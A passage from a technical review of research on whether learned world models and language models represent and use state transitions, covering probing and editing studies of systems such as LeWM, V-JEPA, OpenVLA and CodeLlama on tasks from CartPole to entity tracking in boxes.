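| Single image and true velocities | – | 79.5% (1.8%) | 99.3% (1.3%) |

In the second and third rows, TD-MPC2 and LeWM receive three frames at a time. DreamerV3 always receives one frame but carries a memory from step to step.

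The last row shows the most striking contrast between reward and consistency. After 30 steps, TD-MPC2 was only 5.0% consistent but earned a reward of 865, while LeWM was 94.4% consistent and earned 195.

TD-MPC2 doesn't need accurate long rollouts because it also learns which situations lead to reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on reward allows task-specific shortcuts, or that the controller contains predictive information missing from the transition function. LeWM's planner relies only on rollouts. Thirty steps of CartPole last less than a second, and swinging the pole up takes much longer, so good predictions over 30 steps may not be enough.

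The planner can also cause failures. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied systems like LeWM and found that scoring each plan only by its predicted end point can make a model look worse than it is, because the controller replans before reaching that point. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this problem by scoring the whole predicted path. They also helped LeWM's planner by giving it a decoder trained on true states.

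The comparison between systems may favour LeWM. Half of its training data came from the same kind of random actions as the test episodes, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 collected data with their own improving controllers. But this difference can't explain why DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 did much better with the true state than with images, since they collected data the same way in both cases.

The abstract's conclusion that "none solves the task by actually faithfully modeling the dynamics of the environment" holds for the systems trained on images, which are the ones people normally use, but it is too strong for the experiments as a whole. With the true state as input, LeWM's consistency was still 99.9% after 30 steps, the velocities were almost perfectly decodable, and the planner solved CartPole with a reward of 757. These results come very close to meeting the researchers' own definition of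 a faithful model. The published LeWM accepts only images, so the researchers had to build the version that takes the true state themselves.

LeWM's success with the true state shows that learning to predict one step ahead can produce an accurate transition function for CartPole. The difficulty is in getting a good description of the state from images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider are more cautious in their discussion than in the abstract. They present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and say that other latent world models may not fail in the same ways.

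### Velocity and coordinates

A single image shows where the cart and pole are but not how fast they are moving, so a system has to work out the velocities by comparing frames. The three systems did this imperfectly. In most conditions, probe errors were 0% to 7% of the shuffled baseline for positions and 3% to 22% for velocities. Prediction errors were largest when the cart or pole moved fast.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers gave the image-based systems the true velocities, but only while the systems encoded observations. The transition function still had to predict how the velocities would change during a rollout. TD-MPC2's 10-step consistency rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. LeWM's consistency also rose, though it had less room to improve. The researchers report no effect for DreamerV3, although its 10-step consistency fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. Its velocity error hardly changed,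 so DreamerV3 apparently made little use of the extra input. One possible reason is that the velocities reach the part of DreamerV3 that processes observations but not the part that predicts without observations.

Velocity can't fully explain the differences in consistency. With three frames, TD-MPC2 and LeWM had similar velocity errors, but their consistency was 29.6% and 96.7% respectively. LeWM scored 79.4% with a single frame, which contains no information about velocity. This is probably because the cart and pole don't move far in ten steps, so a model that predicts no change can score fairly well. The researchers therefore also report the score for predicting no change, and the scores of the image-based rollouts fell towards it as the horizon increased.

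Another experiment replaced the images with the five numbers of the true state, scrambled by zero to three layers of a fixed network. Each layer mixed the numbers reversibly, so no information was lost, but the mixed numbers no longer corresponded to separate physical quantities. LeWM solved CartPole with zero or one layer and failed with two or three. The probe's error for positions was about 0.5% with one layer and over 1.5% with two. It was just over 1% for images, where LeWM also failed.

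A system can receive all the information it needs about the state and still not learn to predict it, because it also has to find coordinates in which its transition function can learn how the state changes.

### Simulators of Breakout and Pong

Some learned simulators generate images instead of predicting only a vector. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two simulators trained to imitate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 symbols, and a transformer predicts the symbols for the next frame. DIAMOND starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce the next frame.

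Zhang trained linear probes to decode the ball's position, the paddle's position and the score. The table gives the best R² from any layer for Breakout.

| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
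| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence of learning, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels. The ball results are more informative, although the baselines are probably too low. With shuffled labels, the probes scored about −0.5, while always predicting the average would score about 0. The probes must have overfitted, and overfitting may also have lowered the scores for raw pixels and the untrained model.

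The ball's position also comes mostly from the current image. Probes on the part of IRIS that converts a single frame into symbols already reached an R² of 0.83, and probes on the transformer reached only 0.85. Zhang suggests that the first part identifies the objects and the transformer models their motion. That is plausible, but these probes can't confirm it because they don't test for the ball's velocity. Positions alone aren't a complete state, since two identical frames of Breakout can have different successors depending on whether the ball is going up or down.

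Zhang also shifted the activations in IRIS's fifth layer along each probe's direction and measured how much the predicted symbols changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of about 0.97 for both ball and paddle position. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations. However, larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only the size of the change, so we don't know whether shifting "ball position" to the right made the ball appear further right in the next frame.

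The experiment described for the walker would be practical here because IRIS and DIAMOND take actions as inputs, so the action can be varied while everything else stays the same. A researcher could edit the paddle's position, supply "left" and then "right" as the action, and check where the paddle appears in the next frame. Without such a test, the results support the claim that the position can be decoded and give weak evidence that IRIS uses it, but they don't show anything about the transition rule.

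### Changes of scene in a robot policy

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a robot policy internally predicts the effects of its actions, even though it only has to output the actions. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that receives an image and a written instruction and outputs a movement for a robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations.

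Decoding the current scene would prove little, since the image shows it. Decoding the next scene would prove little either, because it looks almost the same. The researchers therefore probed for the difference between the two. If e(t) is the vector that represents the scene at time t when it enters the network, the probe uses the activations at time t to predict

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t),

where K is 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They used 400 recorded episodes from four sets of tasks.

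The best probes predicted the change in a scene with an R² between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step ahead, and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. The researchers explain that changes over one step are mostly noise, while real movement adds up over longer periods. The higher R² at 30 steps also has a simpler explanation. If two scenes 30 steps apart were unrelated, a probe could still read the current scene from the activations and predict that the later scene would be average. The current scene contributes half the variance of the change, so the probe would have an R² of 0.5 without any information about the later scene beyond its average.

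To control for this effect, Molinari and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the scene vectors that enter the network. These baseline probes would benefit from the effect just as much, but probes with access to the activations did better in every set of tasks and at every horizon. The advantage was less consistent in an early version of OpenVLA, which suggests that it developed with training. The signal was strongest in the middle layers.

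The policy's activations therefore contain information about the coming change that simple probes can't extract from the input. This is closer to a transition than anything Zhang decoded, but it isn't a transition rule. OpenVLA outputs a movement, and the movement affects the next scene. If the activations encode "move the arm left", a probe can learn to predict that the arm will appear further left, even if the network never represents that consequence.

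To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what the network represents about actions it doesn't choose. The recordings pair each scene with only one action and one outcome, so a probe can't test whether the network would predict a different outcome for a different action. (A later section discusses whether an agent's choices can reveal its transition rule.) The researchers also didn't edit any activations. They averaged the activations over all parts of the image, which they say makes such edits impossible with these probes.

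### Where video encoders represent motion

Video models learn from ordinary recordings, without action labels. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. In each model, an encoder turns the visible parts into vectors, and a second network uses them to predict what is missing. VideoMAE-v2 predicts the missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 predicts vectors that represent the missing parts.

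In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined only the encoders. Their first test used pairs of almost identical videos, one of them physically impossible. For example, an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a moving object suddenly reverses. They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell which videos were possible.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the accuracy rose sharply from chance (about 50%) to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but smaller versions did not show it reliably. The researchers call the region where the rise occurs the Physics Emergence Zone.

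Another experiment used purpose-made videos of a single ball with a known velocity and acceleration. Probes could decode the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards. This may be because speed affects how much a small part of the image changes, whichever way the ball is going, while finding the direction requires comparing neighbouring parts over time.

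Attention experiments support this. Blocking attention between nearby parts of the video in these layers lowered the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos from 78.3% to 61.7%, but hardly changed accuracy at classifying still images. Blocking attention only between nearby moments left direction largely decodable, with an R² of 0.83, but lowered accuracy on impossible videos to 51.9%. So both abilities depend on local attention in the same layers, but probably not on exactly the same computation.

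### A circular code for direction

The encoder represents the direction of motion θ with many neurons, whose preferred directions cover the full circle. A neuron that prefers the direction θ₀ responds roughly in proportion to cos(θ − θ₀), so its response weakens gradually as θ moves away from θ₀, and many such neurons together determine θ. The taxi network's compass is similar, but it lies in a single plane, and setting the direction in that plane was enough to steer the taxi.

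The video encoder represents direction many times over, using more than a single plane. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the activations it used, and trained another probe on what remained. In the Physics Emergence Zone, they could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before the probes did no better than chance.

When the researchers edited activations along a single probe's axis to change the direction, the decoded direction was still more than 80° from the target on average, close to the 90° expected from random guessing. When they edited along all the probes' axes at layer 8, the error was less than 0.5°.

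These edits precisely control what a probe decodes, but they aren't evidence about what V-JEPA 2 predicts, because the researchers did not pass the edited activations to the network that fills in the missing parts. An edit along every direction that the probes use should change what they decode, whether or not the rest of the system uses those directions. The edits in the world of two moving discs show that this is a real concern.

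Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders lack the kind of compact physical state, shared across tasks, that a physics engine has, partly because the probes for direction and for impossible events use nearly perpendicular parts of the activations. Only 7% to 13% of the part used for impossible events overlaps with the part used for direction. But a physics engine might produce a similar result, because it would store an object's existence and shape separately from its direction of motion, and many of the impossible videos involve an object that vanishes or changes shape. The many copies of the direction are better evidence against a compact state.

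### Surprise at impossible events

A video model can represent motion accurately in its encoder's activations without predicting where the motion will lead. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested prediction in V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, using a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations.

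The researchers gave V-JEPA the first part of a video, and its predictor computed vectors for the frames that should follow. They then encoded the real frames and measured the distance, which they call surprise, between the two sets of vectors. In each pair of videos, they took the one with greater surprise as V-JEPA's answer for which was impossible. The test required no further training, so a probe can't have learned the distinction.

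V-JEPA's accuracy, where chance is 50%, was 98% on pairs from IntPhys, which Joseph and colleagues also used, and 66% and 62% on pairs from two other collections. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best result for each model and type of event. Untrained networks still scored near chance when the researchers did the same for them.

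Surprise is a version of transition consistency without actions. It compares an update of the encoded past with an encoding of what came next. But the test requires only that the update fits the possible video better than the impossible one. A system that predicted objects would keep their shape and stay roughly in place could do well on vanishing objects without predicting how anything moves. The results fit this concern. In a separate analysis, a smaller V-JEPA clearly outperformed untrained networks on object permanence in all three collections, but showed no significant improvement on collisions, which require predicting how objects affect each other. Garrido and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the low frame rate.

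Joseph and colleagues could decode whether a video was physically possible from the encoder of VideoMAE-v2's largest version, but Garrido and colleagues found that the model's prediction error was hardly better than an untrained network's at identifying the impossible video. These results are compatible because a probe trained on labelled examples can pick out whatever information separates the videos, even if that information has little effect on the prediction. VideoMAE-v2 also predicts pixels, so errors in texture and lighting may hide the difference between an object that is present and one that has vanished.

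### Training for faithful transitions

Gonzalez Laiz, Schneider and two colleagues have also tried to build a system that avoids the failures they found. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, made two main changes to the usual design. First, the transition function predicts how fast the vector is changing instead of predicting the next vector directly:

z(t + Δt) = z(t) + Δt × f̂(z(t), a).

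Second, training penalises errors over a rollout of 10 to 40 steps instead of only one. Small, systematic errors build up over a rollout, as they did for the walker whose network added 9 instead of 10, so training on longer rollouts penalises them much more.

One version of world2vec prevents collapse with contrastive learning, in which it learns to tell the true next vector from those of other moments. The other prevents it with the same Gaussian term as LeWM. The table shows consistency one second ahead, averaged over the three tasks, and the reward for each task, out of a maximum of 1,000. All the systems received images.

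| System | Consistency | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |

LeWM's score can't be compared with the 96.7% in the earlier table because the training data and prediction horizon were different. The consistency comparison also puts the other systems at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose world2vec's settings by how well it predicted on data like the test data, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had trained to earn rewards. A fairer comparison is with a small system the researchers built the same way as world2vec but without the two changes. Its consistency was 37% or 51%, depending on how it avoided collapse, and it failed all three tasks.

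Longer rollouts in training seem to matter most. In the Gaussian version, lengthening them from 1 step to 20 raised consistency from 59% to 90% on Pendulum, from 62% to 99% on Reacher and from 0% to 86% on CartPole. Predicting the rate of change also helped overall, although the contrastive version reached 95.1% consistency without this when the vector had only as many numbers as the true state.

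The system still can't solve CartPole from images, even though its rollouts appear accurate. The Gaussian version had a consistency of 88.9%, but a nonlinear probe could decode the state with an R² of only 0.39. The system predicts its own vectors well, which gives it a high consistency score, but those vectors leave out much of the information it needs about the cart and pole. The contrastive version did better, with an R² of 0.80, but still failed the task. When the researchers replaced the images with scrambled versions of the positions and angles, both versions solved CartPole, even with five layers of scrambling. The remaining problem is therefore probably extracting the state from images.

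Because the transition function gives a rate of change rather than the state one fixed step later, researchers can also change the step length after training. They trained a world2vec model on Reacher at 10 steps per second, then ran it at 50 by dividing Δt by five. In a demonstration from one starting position, it earned a reward of 952, compared with 903 at the original rate.

Finally, Schmidt and colleagues tried to read the transition rule as a formula. They replaced the transition function with a weighted sum of simple terms, such as z₁, z₂² and z₁z₂, and penalised large weights so that most would be close to zero. They trained this version on 71 chaotic systems whose equations are known, using 50 scrambled numbers as observations instead of images. One of the systems, called Sprott A, obeys

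ẋ = y, ẏ = −x + yz, ż = 1 − y²,

where a dot means the rate of change. Across the 71 systems, the formulas predicted about as well as an ordinary neural network did. Random disturbances in the true system made the state easier to recover. In the typical system, a linear function of the learned vectors matched the true state with an R² of about 0.7 without disturbances and 0.97 with the largest ones. The researchers suggest that disturbances help because they make the state vary in every direction.

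The researchers show recovered equations for Sprott A, which they chose from the ten systems with the most consistent rollouts because its formulas agreed best between training runs. The example therefore shows what the method can achieve, not its typical result. The learned coordinates are mixtures of x, y and z, so the equations were recognizable only after the researchers used the true states to convert them back. For a system whose true states are unknown, they would have a formula in the learned coordinates but could not convert it.

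## Changing situations described in text

A video model receives pictures of the world it predicts. A language model receives only sentences about a world, such as these:

*The key is in box A. Move everything in box A to box B. Where is the key?*

The state is the location of each object, and the second sentence works like an action. Under the transition rule, everything that was in box A is in box B after the move, so the key is in box B. Entity tracking is the task of answering such questions as a text describes successive changes.

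A model could do this in two ways. It could update the key's location as it reads each sentence and report the current location when the question comes. Or it could work out the location only when the question comes, by looking back at the sentence that places the key in box A and the later one that moves the contents of A to B. Finding the last sentence that mentions the key isn't enough, because the sentence that moves the key refers only to the contents of A.

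In most current language models, the activations at each word depend only on that word and earlier ones, so the second sentence can't change the activations at "key" in the first. To keep a running record, the model has to write the new location into the activations at later words, and it has to do this for every object because the question comes later. If the model instead looks back once the question arrives, it needs only the steps relevant to that question. But each step may depend on the one before, and the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take.

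### How text differs from a game

The moves of an Othello game determine all 64 squares, but the sentences about the key leave almost everything open, including what else the boxes contain. In his talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) therefore describes the state as an information state, which includes only what the text has established so far. Each sentence updates this state, an idea from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics. Some updates are only implied. For example, "She gave it to him" implies that he now has the object and she doesn't. Researchers have to decide which of these consequences belong to the state before they can check whether a model represents them.

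A language model may also have learned the answer in training. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations at place names and recovered the places' latitudes and longitudes. This is evidence of stored facts rather than updates, since a city's location doesn't change during a text. Studies of entity tracking avoid the problem by assigning objects to boxes arbitrarily.

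Researchers don't know in advance which variables a language model uses. The obvious candidate is that it represents "the key is in box B", but it might instead represent that the key was the first object in the text. Several studies found something close to the second.

### Beakers, doors and boxes

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, were among the first to decode changing situations from language models. They used BART and T5, both small by current standards, and gave them instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, as well as text from adventure games. A language model encoded each statement about an object, such as "the door is locked", as a vector p. A linear probe then scored the statement's truth as hᵀWp, where h is an activation vector from the text and W is the matrix the probe learns.

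According to Andreas, the probes recovered the complete state of about 75% of the beakers and at least 95% of the objects in the games. But assuming that no beaker ever changes already gives 63%, so most of the score for beakers doesn't reflect tracking. The study also found that the representations influence the text the models generate. Andreas suspects that the models mostly associate each object with the latest text about it and what that text implies, which they could do without applying a transition rule to an earlier state.

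In 2023, Kim and Schuster introduced a harder test that most later studies build on. The model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by 1 to 12 operations that change the contents, and then has to list what is in each box (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*). If no operation affects a box, the model can copy the answer from the initial description, so only the other boxes test tracking. Models did better at this after training on computer code, as the paper's title indicates.

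### No running record of the boxes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the boxes to test directly for a running record. Their texts describe objects being put into boxes, removed and moved between boxes, then end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the activations at that last word. One set of probes predicted which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. Another predicted only whether each object was in the box named at the end.

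For objects that appeared in the text, the probes for all the boxes were less than 30% accurate on CodeLlama-13B (chance is about 12%), while the probes for the named box were nearly 90% accurate (chance is about 50%). The probes for all the boxes did no better at the full stop after the last operation, before the final sentence begins. So the model apparently collects the contents of one box when the text names that box.

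The model could still store each box's current contents at a different word, and these probes would miss it. But Tang and colleagues also tried to decode a box's new contents from the words of the operation that changed them, and that failed too.

The model doesn't seem to work through the operations one at a time in successive layers at the last word. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be decodable in earlier layers than its final contents, but both were decodable at around the same layers. The networks that tracked permutations did combine moves over successive layers, but researchers had trained them specifically on that task. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because their operations name the objects involved. A model can collect "watch" from "Put the watch into Box 1" without working out any intermediate state, which it couldn't do with "Move everything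 in box A to box B".

### Labels that connect boxes to objects

Earlier studies, using texts in which nothing changes, showed how a model can look up the contents of a box. As Tang and colleagues summarise this work, the model gives a box and its contents a shared label, called an order ID, that reflects where they appeared in the text. If the peach in box 1 is the second item, "peach" and "box 1" both carry the label for "second". When the text mentions box 1 again, some attention heads find its earlier mention and retrieve the label, and others use the label to find "peach" and copy it. Later work found that models combine this method with at least two others.

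Tang and colleagues found a similar mechanism in CodeLlama-13B for objects that an operation puts into a box. The model used mostly different heads to connect the new object to the box, but passed on the object's position in the same part of the activations.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied an operation that doesn't name the objects it affects. In their example, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The items in boxes S and R are then swapped, and the question is what box R contains. A model could swap the contents in its representation as soon as it processes the operation. Or it could keep the original labels and, when answering the question, look for the label of box S instead of R.

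The researchers tested these possibilities in two Gemma and two Llama models by copying activations between runs with different boxes or objects. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. If the model had stored the sock in a new record for box R, information about the sock should have gone through that record. Copying activations at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer for one box, but replacing a complete updated record should have affected the answers for every box in the swap.

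In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. To test whether some of these heads compare labels, Oh and Demberg edited their queries and keys, the two vectors whose dot product determines how strongly a head attends to a word. They averaged the queries for each label and added the difference between two averages:

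q′ = q + μ(new label) − μ(old label).

This switched the heads' strongest attention from the words with the old label to those with the new one in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random edit of the same size. When the researchers also changed the keys of the original words to match the new query, the rate fell to 12%, as expected if the heads attend by matching labels. The pattern was weaker in the larger Gemma model, and in the Llama models the label information was mainly in the keys.

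This study tests updating, because no sentence says that the sock is in box R. But the models seem to apply the swap to the question rather than to the boxes, turning "What is in R now?" into "What was in S at the start?" For a single swap, this correctly applies the transition rule in reverse. A series of swaps would require one substitution after another, a case Oh and Demberg leave to future work. Their extra experiments added more boxes and a second swap, but only as distractions.

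### Removing an object from every box

When an operation takes an object out of a box, the earlier sentence saying it was there is still in the text, so the model has to avoid copying the object from it. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks the object as removed and then ranks it lower as a possible answer, even when the question is about a different box.

Probes could decode the mark at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence. Erasing it at the object's name often made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect. So the activations contain information about which box lost the object, but the model's answer depends on a mark that applies to the object in every box.

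In the original test, each object appears in only one box, so removing it everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of text in which removing the object everywhere gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models wrongly omitted the object, and how often erasing the mark at the best single layer restored it.

| Text | Model | Object wrongly omitted | Restored by the edit |
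| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes the hat from box 0 when it is in box 3, then asks about box 3 | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 59% |
| Removes the pill from box 0 when box 3 also has a pill, then asks about box 3 | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 74% |
| Removes the peach from box 1, puts it in box 0, then asks about box 0 | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
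| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 50% |

The first kind of text is the least convincing because the instruction is impossible to follow, and a reasonable reader might assume that the writer meant box 3. CodeLlama-13B still failed more than half the time on the other two, which have clear answers. The edit helped least when the text put the object back, probably because the model then has to work out which operation came last.

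The correct rule for removal depends on both the box and the object, but the model's rule mostly ignores the box. Like the Othello neuron that ignores disc colours, it works on familiar cases because the detail it ignores rarely matters there. Llama 3.1 70B made fewer of these mistakes and almost never failed to put an object back. The researchers suspect models also have a removal mechanism specific to each box, but that it is usually too weak to override the general one.

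### Keeping only what the task needs

If a model doesn't represent every box, its task may not require it to. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argue that researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about language models because they didn't control for what each task requires. Li, Cao and Cheung use the theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning. An abstraction φ groups states, and its level depends on what the states in a group must have in common.

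In the researchers' task, the model receives a description of a row of containers and has to output the actions that would rearrange their contents. In one example, the agent has just reached a container that holds a letter. The agent has to take the letter, then fetch a key from the container on the left, and later move a beer from one container on the right to another.

| Level of abstraction | What states in a group share | What the model must keep in the example |
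| --- | --- | --- |
| World | The effects and reward of every action | The agent's location, and the current and desired location of every object |
| Value (Q*) | The best total reward possible after each action | The agent's location, what it holds and what is within reach, the next object, and the containers it still has to visit |
| Policy (π*) | The best next action | The next object is the letter, and it is within reach |

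At the world level, if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the same action must lead from both states to the same group. A model can then update the group without knowing the full state. Grouping the walker's states by legal moves violated this condition. The other two levels don't require it. A model that keeps only "take the letter" can choose the right action, but it can't work out the next state from that alone.

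With only examples in the prompt, Llama 2 13B and Mistral achieved the desired arrangement in about 2% to 3% of cases on the simpler of two datasets. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 88% and 92%. The researchers then trained small nonlinear probes on the activations that the models use to predict the next action. Models that performed the task well tended to keep the information needed to choose actions more than they kept the complete state or the information needed to predict future states. Models that performed near chance kept none of these three kinds of information well.

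This fits the results for the boxes, but it shows only what the models keep at one word, not everything they can use. The initial description stays available through attention, so a model can drop the coat's location while it is fetching the letter and look that location up later. The study probes states that actions have changed but doesn't test how a model gets from one state to the next.

Li, Cao and Cheung also suggest that Othello-GPT might keep only the information it needs to choose legal moves. Probes could still decode most of the board, because the legal moves reveal most of it. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier fit this idea, since the networks often produced incorrect boards that had exactly the right legal moves.

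### Maps that models form but barely use

A model can also build a representation from a text and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and took a random walk across it. The model receives only the words in the order of the walk. Park and colleagues had shown in 2025 that the activations for these words come to reflect the grid. One measure of this is

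E = Σ over neighbours ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i. A low E means that words on neighbouring squares have similar vectors.

Lepori and colleagues found such maps in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and in OLMo 2 13B. They then tested whether the models could use the maps. After the walk, the prompt gave several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two squares in one direction, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best scores were about 40%, on a 4 × 4 grid. Some models scored over 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, so they could learn the rule from the pairs.

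Even the 40% may not come from using the map. A 4 × 4 grid has only eight pairs of squares that are two steps apart in a given direction, and the prompt included six of them. Those six pairs use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses another. A model that guessed among the remaining three would be right 33% of the time. For moves of one square, a model that chose a word that had appeared next to the given word in the walk would also score about 33%.

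The maps may be an artefact of averaging. If the activations for each word contain traces of the words just before it, averaging over many visits mixes each word with its neighbours. Words on neighbouring squares would then become similar even if the model never computed a position. Lepori and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would explain why a decodable map contributes so little to the answers.

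They also tested GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, which were among the leading models in 2025 and reason in writing before they answer. These models did better than the smaller ones when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt listed the coordinates. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* likewise reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash was 80% to 86% accurate on small mazes when the prompt specified which squares connect. These results show how well the models can use a map in the prompt, but not what they represent internally.

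In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found that solved examples can help when each has its own walk and a new assignment of words to squares. They put up to 32 of these before the question. Lepori and colleagues had tried a few solved examples without success, but their examples kept the same assignment. The new examples improved accuracy on all five maps for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and there were also improvements in newer models, including Gemma 4 and Ministral 3.

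Linear probes could decode which squares were neighbours about equally well with and without the solved examples, so the models had not learned a better map. With the examples, the map was in a different part of the activations. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map and compared the effect with erasing a random part of the activations of the same size. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the random edit did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included examples. The models therefore seem to use the map more when they are given examples, although the researchers say this explains only part of the improvement. The examples can also teach shortcuts, such as eliminating words that have already appeared.

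The squares stay fixed throughout each text, and the study explicitly excludes state transitions. Moving two squares resembles a transition, but erasing the map shows only that the answer depends on the map. A stronger test would change one word's position on the map and leave the text unchanged. If the model uses the map to work out the move, its answer should change to the word two squares from the new position.

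## What decoding and editing can establish about a transition rule

Suppose a researcher moves a word on a language model's internal map and the answer changes as the map predicts. It takes four inferences to conclude from such experiments that a network has a transition rule:

1. A probe can decode the state, so the network represents it.
2. Editing the state changes the output, so the network uses it.
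3. The next state follows from the edited one, so the network has the rule.
4. The rule holds in every test, so it holds elsewhere.

Each inference can fail even when the researcher carries out the experiment perfectly.

### How much the probe learns by itself

Activations often identify the input exactly, so a flexible enough probe can compute the state by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, out of 45, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random part of speech that never changed, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is a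 probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the largest one could have got most of its score by memorising words. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because shuffled labels follow no pattern, so every probe fails on them when tested on new data.

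Suppose the activations for the walker on the walled line contain only its moves, coded as +1 and −1, and a linear probe is trained to detect whether the walker is at 1. The control task assigns each possible sequence of moves a fixed, random "yes" or "no". After two moves there are four sequences and 16 ways to label them, and a linear probe can fit 14 of those perfectly. After three moves it can fit 104 of 256, and after four only 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%. It can fit the real labels perfectly in all three cases, so a perfect score is almost no evidence after two moves but much stronger evidence after four. A probe with a large enough hidden layer could fit every labelling in all three cases.

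Low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model itself. The method scored 74% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that it learned less by itself than ordinary probes do. Each word always gets the same random label, and the activations identify the word, so the network may supply much of what the control task needs.

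The control also has to test for the specific shortcut the researcher suspects. On the original line, the walker is always at an odd-numbered position after an even number of moves, so a probe that can read only the number of moves beats guessing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes that predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer. One control gives every vector at the same point in the reasoning the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same point, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

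Probes for the next state need their own control because, if the activations identify the current state, a probe can memorise which state follows it. A researcher could check for this by measuring how well the same probe learns a made-up transition table. Testing on states left out of training, as in the taxi study, rules out memorisation, but the probe could still have learned a general rule that the network has not.

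### Edits that create their own mechanism

An edit can change the output in the expected way through a mechanism that the network never normally uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a small example of a network that outputs its input x. Its three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₂ is 0 for every input and the output doesn't depend on h₁.

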